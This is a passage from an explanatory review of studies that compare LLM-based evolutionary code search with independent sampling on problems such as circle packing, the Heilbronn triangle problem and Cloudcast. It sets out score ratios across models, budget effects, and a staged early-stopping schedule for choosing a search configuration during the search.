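How a system produces each candidate can matter more than the archive. Ishibashi and colleagues gave Vesper and OpenEvolve the same model and 40 million tokens for packing circles. Vesper's coding agent tested and corrected its own programs, so it produced only 452 candidates, but its best packing scored 2.636. OpenEvolve generated each candidate in a single reply, producing 1,510 and reaching 2.541. Both systems are evolutionary and use islands, so the archive probably doesn't explain the difference. The comparison covers one problem and two runs per setting.

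### Reasons to think evolution does better than this

Oved and colleagues compared evolution with independent sampling only up to about a fifth of the tokens that evolution had used, because they then ran out of independent samples. At that point sampling had levelled off but evolution was still improving, so they regard the measured margins as lower bounds. A search with a much larger budget might gain more from evolution, though not much more in circle packing, where the best runs were already near the record.

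A margin of a few per cent can also decide whether a search sets a new record. Evolution led by 4% on circle packing, where independent sampling stopped at a total radius of about 2.53, below the earlier record of 2.634. AlphaEvolve improved on that record by less than 0.002. Independent sampling with a stronger generator, Gemini 2.5 Pro, closed most of the gap, reaching 2.632 in Gideoni and colleagues' experiment.

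The most important objection is that the result for 12 of 15 combinations comes from one small model. Oved and colleagues repeated parts of the comparison with two other models. The table shows evolution's score divided by independent sampling's score when both use the same number of tokens, with the range across the three search systems.

| Problem | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
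|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 | not tested |
| Circle packing | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 | not tested |
| Cloudcast | 0.99–1.05 | not tested | 1.53–1.59 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.02–1.04 | not tested | 1.15–1.25 |
| Serving language models | 1.00 | not tested | 1.06–1.15 |

With Gemini, evolution won by more than 5% in all nine combinations. The average ratio was 1.30 with Gemini and 1.02 with GPT-5 mini on the same nine. Over all three models, the margin was 5% or less in 13 of 30 combinations. So the claim that evolution barely beats sampling holds for GPT-5 mini on four of these problems, but not for language models in general.

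These studies also cover a narrow range of problems. Circle packing appears in all of them and Heilbronn in most. The models are mostly small or date from 2025. The evolutionary systems are open-source, so OpenEvolve's poor results don't show that AlphaEvolve's unpublished archive is equally unhelpful. One of Gideoni and colleagues' problems is to find how many spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions, and none of the $20 searches got past 438. AlphaEvolve had reached 593, probably with a far larger budget and more expert knowledge, and cheap experiments can't show how much its archive contributed.

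### Which tasks reward evolution

The Heilbronn problem allows a long series of improvements, according to Oved and colleagues, so editing a good program keeps producing better results. The reason may be that 11 points form 165 triangles and moving one point changes 45 of them, so a change that enlarges the smallest triangle can easily create a smaller one elsewhere. In circle packing, a single program can get close to the record if it chooses sensible centres and calls a standard optimisation routine, so an independently sampled program may already do most of the search.

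Gideoni and colleagues' results on the Heilbronn problem support the same conclusion. Independent sampling scored lowest, at 0.0334, ShinkaEvolve reached 0.0356, and sequential conditioned sampling matched AlphaEvolve's 0.0365. Sequential conditioned sampling builds on earlier programs, but it does not favour high-scoring ones or keep a varied archive.

Writing fast kernels may be another task of this kind, since even the untrained generator in the TTT-Discover experiments did far better when it built on earlier candidates than when it started from scratch.

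Refinement also helps only when there is room to improve. Xing and colleagues found that it added 0.10 to Qwen3-8B's score on the point-spreading problem with 128 calls, but only 0.02 with 512, when the scores were already close to the best published result. A model may also be too weak to write a valid program to build on. Llama-3.1-8B wrote none for the Heilbronn problem in any of its OpenEvolve runs of 512 calls.

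Another feature is how rarely the generator produces the right approach. Suppose 2% of its programs use an approach that leads to the best solutions. Ten samples then have an 18% chance of including one, and a hundred have an 87% chance. A search that settles early on the best of its first ten programs will usually spend the rest of its budget refining the wrong idea. Some of Xing and colleagues' greedy runs on Heilbronn got stuck this way, and the average score was 0.68. When they spread the same 512 calls over ten runs and gave more calls to the promising ones, the average rose to 0.87, with a large standard error of 0.17.

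These features are easier to recognise after a search than before it. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) reports that the gains over independent sampling are highly sensitive to the task design, starting program, evaluator and model. On the Cloudcast problem, for example, evolution had almost no advantage with GPT-5 mini but an advantage of more than 50% with Gemini.

Gupta and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the search method during the search. By the halfway point, a run's score correlated with its final score at above 0.7 on 11 of their 12 combinations. In one schedule, 12 runs with different configurations start together, and the system keeps the best 5 after a quarter of the run, 2 after half and 1 after three quarters. The total cost is

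(12 + 5 + 2 + 1) × ¼ = 5 full runs.

In simulations based on recorded runs, this schedule averaged 85.8% of the benchmark score, compared with 84.4% for five greedy runs and 82.5% for five runs of one randomly chosen configuration.
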